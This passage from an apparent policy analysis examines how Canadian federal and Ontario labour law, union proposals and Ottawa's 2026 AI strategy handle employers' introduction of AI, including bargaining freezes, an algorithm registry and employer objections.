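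The job cuts at Telus and Bell give some reason for caution about the federal Code's rules, which cover communications companies. The rules may not have applied to those cuts, perhaps because of an exemption or because the companies gave other reasons for them. If the rules did apply, the companies could still cut the jobs, because the Code requires notice and sometimes bargaining but does not require an employer to keep anyone.

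A Saskatchewan dispute shows how an employer can contest the definition. MLT Aikins' *Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board* describes a company that told its union more than 100 days ahead that it would close its Regina plant. The union called the closure a technological or organizational change and gave statutory notice to bargain an adjustment plan. The company disputed that description but took part in talks, which produced no plan. It closed the plant 86 days after the union's notice, and the union complained to the labour board that this was too soon.

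### The freeze on working conditions in Ontario

Ontario law gives unions some protection if an employer introduces AI during negotiations. Section 86 of the Labour Relations Act freezes employees' wages, working conditions, rights and privileges, but only once a party has given notice to bargain and the old agreement is no longer in operation.

If an employer breaks the freeze during a renewal, the union can go to arbitration as if the old agreement were still in force.

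In a hypothetical case, a city's collective agreement expires on 31 December, after the union has given notice to bargain. For years, supervisors have let recreation workers choose their shifts by seniority. In February, the city introduces software that assigns shifts by predicted demand. The union could argue that the city has changed a condition of employment, and it would have a good case if the old agreement guaranteed the seniority system. If the software only collected workers' choices and still applied seniority, the union would have little basis for a complaint.

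The federal freeze is worded more favourably for unions. It restricts only the employer and protects only the rights of employees and their union, while Ontario's also protects the employer's existing rights, such as its freedom to buy software.

For most employers in Ontario, the freeze ends 14 days after the labour minister tells the parties there will be no conciliation board, or seven days after the minister releases a report from a conciliation board or mediator. The city could then impose its scheduling software, but it would risk a strike.

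The longer freeze in hospitals can last well over a year, but it would not require a hospital to disclose a system that leaves working conditions formally unchanged. An employer can also avoid the freeze by installing the software while an agreement is in force.

### Proposals for new law

Blair wants Ontario to copy sections 51 to 55 of the federal Code into its Labour Relations Act. Employers and unions would then have to bargain over major technological changes unless their agreement provided otherwise. He argues this would set a minimum standard and keep employers from simply imposing such changes. He would also offer tax cuts and training grants to reward employers that teach their staff new skills.

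His proposal concerns private-sector workers because he mistakenly assumes that public-sector workers already have the federal rules. Ontario's hospitals, cities and ministries come under provincial labour law, so the gap he describes also affects OPSEU and most of CUPE's Ontario members.

Copying the federal text word for word would cause problems in the public sector. A hospital employer could never complete the steps required before a strike, because hospital strikes are illegal. The province would have to provide another way to end the reopened talks, probably interest arbitration. Ontario's Act also excludes college employees and leaves teachers mostly to a separate statute, so the province would have to amend other laws to cover them.

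Even with those fixes, the federal test would not cover some of the changes that worry unions. In the laboratory example, the analyser's AI feature might not count as a different kind of equipment, and six technologists might not be a "significant number" in a unit of several hundred employees.

A second proposal deals with software that manages people. Farzad Shahinfard, a policy analyst writing in Policy Options, wants a public registry of "labour algorithms". An employer would have to file a record of any tool that decides or significantly shapes hiring, scheduling, pay, productivity targets, discipline or dismissal. The record would include:

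- what the system does, which decisions it affects and what worker data it uses;
- whether its rules, thresholds or data sources have changed;
- who is responsible for human review;
- how a worker can challenge a result.

Employers would not have to publish source code, and regulators would receive some details in confidence. Ottawa could start with companies with federal contracts, and provinces could adopt the registry through their own laws.

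The registry would be a large improvement for hospital employees over Ontario's inventory of AI uses, which leaves hospitals out. A nurse could look up whether software ranked her for extra shifts. But the registry would not include a transcription program that replaced a typist without scoring or scheduling anyone.

CUPE asks for the most. In its March 2026 brief to a Senate committee, it called for laws that would make employers inform and consult unions before introducing any AI system, report on their AI and data use every year, and negotiate over harm from technological change. Employers would also have to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI.

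CUPE wants employers that monitor workers to have to prove that collecting the data was reasonable, necessary and proportional. This would be a considerable change, because in most disputes about workplace rules the union first has to bring a grievance. CUPE also wants algorithms audited for bias before employers use them in employment decisions, and every year afterwards.

The brief's proposal on automated decisions goes further than the "only" wording in CUPE's bargaining guide. It would prohibit significant decisions "based on output" from algorithmic management systems, which could stop a manager from relying on a software recommendation even after reviewing it.

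Other unions want similar changes. PIPSC, which represents professionals in the federal public service, has called for an independent regulator of the government's AI use and a permanent joint committee with unions. The Canadian Labour Congress, the main national federation of unions, was among more than a dozen labour organizations that met federal AI minister Evan Solomon in the spring. Solomon said their main concerns included training, the transparency of algorithms and keeping a person involved in decisions, according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*.

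| Proposal | Main duty on employers | Who it would protect | Effect on Ontario's public employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's copy of the federal rules | 120 days' notice, and bargaining over serious harm | Unionized employees | Cities and universities directly, others only with further changes |
| Registry in Policy Options | Public record of algorithms that manage workers | Employees and job applicants | Only if Ontario adopts it |
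| CUPE's Senate brief | Notice, consultation, negotiation, and limits on monitoring and algorithms | Unionized and non-union workers | Mostly only if Ontario passes its own laws |

Unions have begun to lobby the provinces, which control most labour law. In July, NUPGE (2026) held an AI event on the eve of a premiers' meeting in Charlottetown, and the premiers of British Columbia and New Brunswick attended. NUPGE's president, Bert Blundon, called for impact assessments, consultation and openness about costs.

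The federal government has been consulting on modernizing its labour relations law. Unifor (2026) responded that the existing timetable for starting negotiations was sufficient.

### Ottawa's AI strategy and the labour council

In June 2026 the federal government published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which promises to make AI adoption "pro-worker". It says workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI, but it creates no right to notice, consultation or bargaining.

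The government's firmer commitments concern jobs and training. It plans up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people by 2031, half of them through student placements and summer jobs. It also expects AI adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by then. For people already in work, it will assess existing training and expand employer-led programs. New "Workforce Alliances" in six sectors will bring governments, employers, unions and colleges together to identify skills gaps.

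These measures might help a hospital clerk find a course, but they would not give her paid time to attend it or a job afterwards. HRD's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, written for human resources managers, noted that the strategy did not mention mandatory duties for employers. Unions criticized the same omission. NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) called for "effective and enforceable rules", and CUPE's *Liberal AI strategy puts Big Tech ahead of workers* objected that the strategy did nothing to strengthen income support for people who lose their jobs to AI.

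The government has given unions a regular place to make these arguments. Hemmadi (2026) reported that Solomon announced an AI and labour advisory group on 7 May. His office told BetaKit that the group would be a "standing consultation mechanism" and would advise on AI's effects on the labour market and on rules that affect workers. CUPE (2026) reported that the AI and Labour Advisory Council first met in October. Its members include representatives of 12 unions, as well as Solomon, John Zerucelli, who is the secretary of state for labour, and Senator Hassan Yussuff.

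The council advises ministers. As described, it has no power to make rules, investigate an employer or settle a dispute. Its influence will depend on whether ministers act on its advice, and those ministers have no direct control over labour relations in Ontario's hospitals or cities.

At the first meeting, CUPE asked the government to amend Bill C-36, a federal privacy bill, to include several limits like those in the union's bargaining guide, such as a ban on facial and emotion recognition at work. Those limits would protect a flight attendant but not an Ontario nurse. CUPE's request for better Employment Insurance could help both, because that program is national.

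### Employers' objections

Employers can object first that legal requirements could delay useful AI systems. The federal strategy describes CHARTWatch, an AI system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. A study found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital started using it. If a law had delayed the system by four months, patients might have died in the meantime.

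A union could answer that hospitals spend months testing such a system and training staff, and that the notice period could run at the same time. A law could also exempt urgent safety measures. The delay would be harder to avoid if the union applied to reopen bargaining, because nobody could predict how long the talks would take.

The burden on employers would vary with the proposal. The registry would require them to update their filings whenever a system changed materially, and a small municipality might need outside help to describe software it had bought from a vendor. Well-run employers may already do much of this work. The law firm Torys (2026) advises employers to document how they use AI in employment decisions, who is accountable and when a person must review the result. CUPE's demand for consultation on every AI system would be much more burdensome, for the same reason that the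 hospital board found OPSEU's proposed notice onerous.

The competitiveness argument starts from Canada's slow adoption of AI. According to the Government of Canada, about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses have adopted it, compared with 26% in Germany. A company might reasonably fear that mandatory bargaining would put it further behind, especially if its competitors in other provinces did not have to bargain.

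The strategy also contains evidence against that argument. Among Canadian firms that do not use AI, 78% say they don't see how it would benefit their goods or services, and weaker labour rules would not solve that problem. Competition is also a weaker argument for hospitals and cities than for manufacturers, because hospitals and cities will not lose customers to a faster rival. These public employers have a stronger objection, which is that public money pays for every hour spent on notices.

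### Legislation or bargaining

A law would cover far more people than contracts can. It would apply to strong and weak unions alike, and rules on monitoring could also protect non-union employees. Blair's version would cover only unionized workers, because the employer would give the notice to the union.

Whether legislation or bargaining is faster depends on when a contract expires. A statute could help CUPE's Toronto city workers before their agreements expire at the end of 2028, but only if the province acted faster than it has on the AI regulations under its 2024 law. OPSEU's hospital and LCBO members will return to bargaining sooner.

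Contracts fit individual workplaces better than legislation does. A laboratory and a library need different rules on staffing and monitoring, and a province-wide law would probably use general words such as "significant". The federal Code partly solves this by letting an employer and a union replace its rules with their own. An employer that wants to avoid the 120-day wait then has a reason to offer something in exchange, such as retraining or a guarantee against layoffs.

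The best argument for a law like the federal one is that the federal board has express power to stop a change and return people to their jobs, which Article 12 of OPSEU's hospital agreement does not give an arbitrator. A registry would need a regulator with enough staff to check the filings. Otherwise, employers could leave systems out with little risk.

A new law could also make it harder for hospital unions to win a stronger clause. The August board refused OPSEU's proposal partly because Article 12 already covered AI-related change. If Ontario adopted the federal notice rule, hospitals could tell the next board that the legislature had dealt with the issue and employees needed nothing more in their contract.
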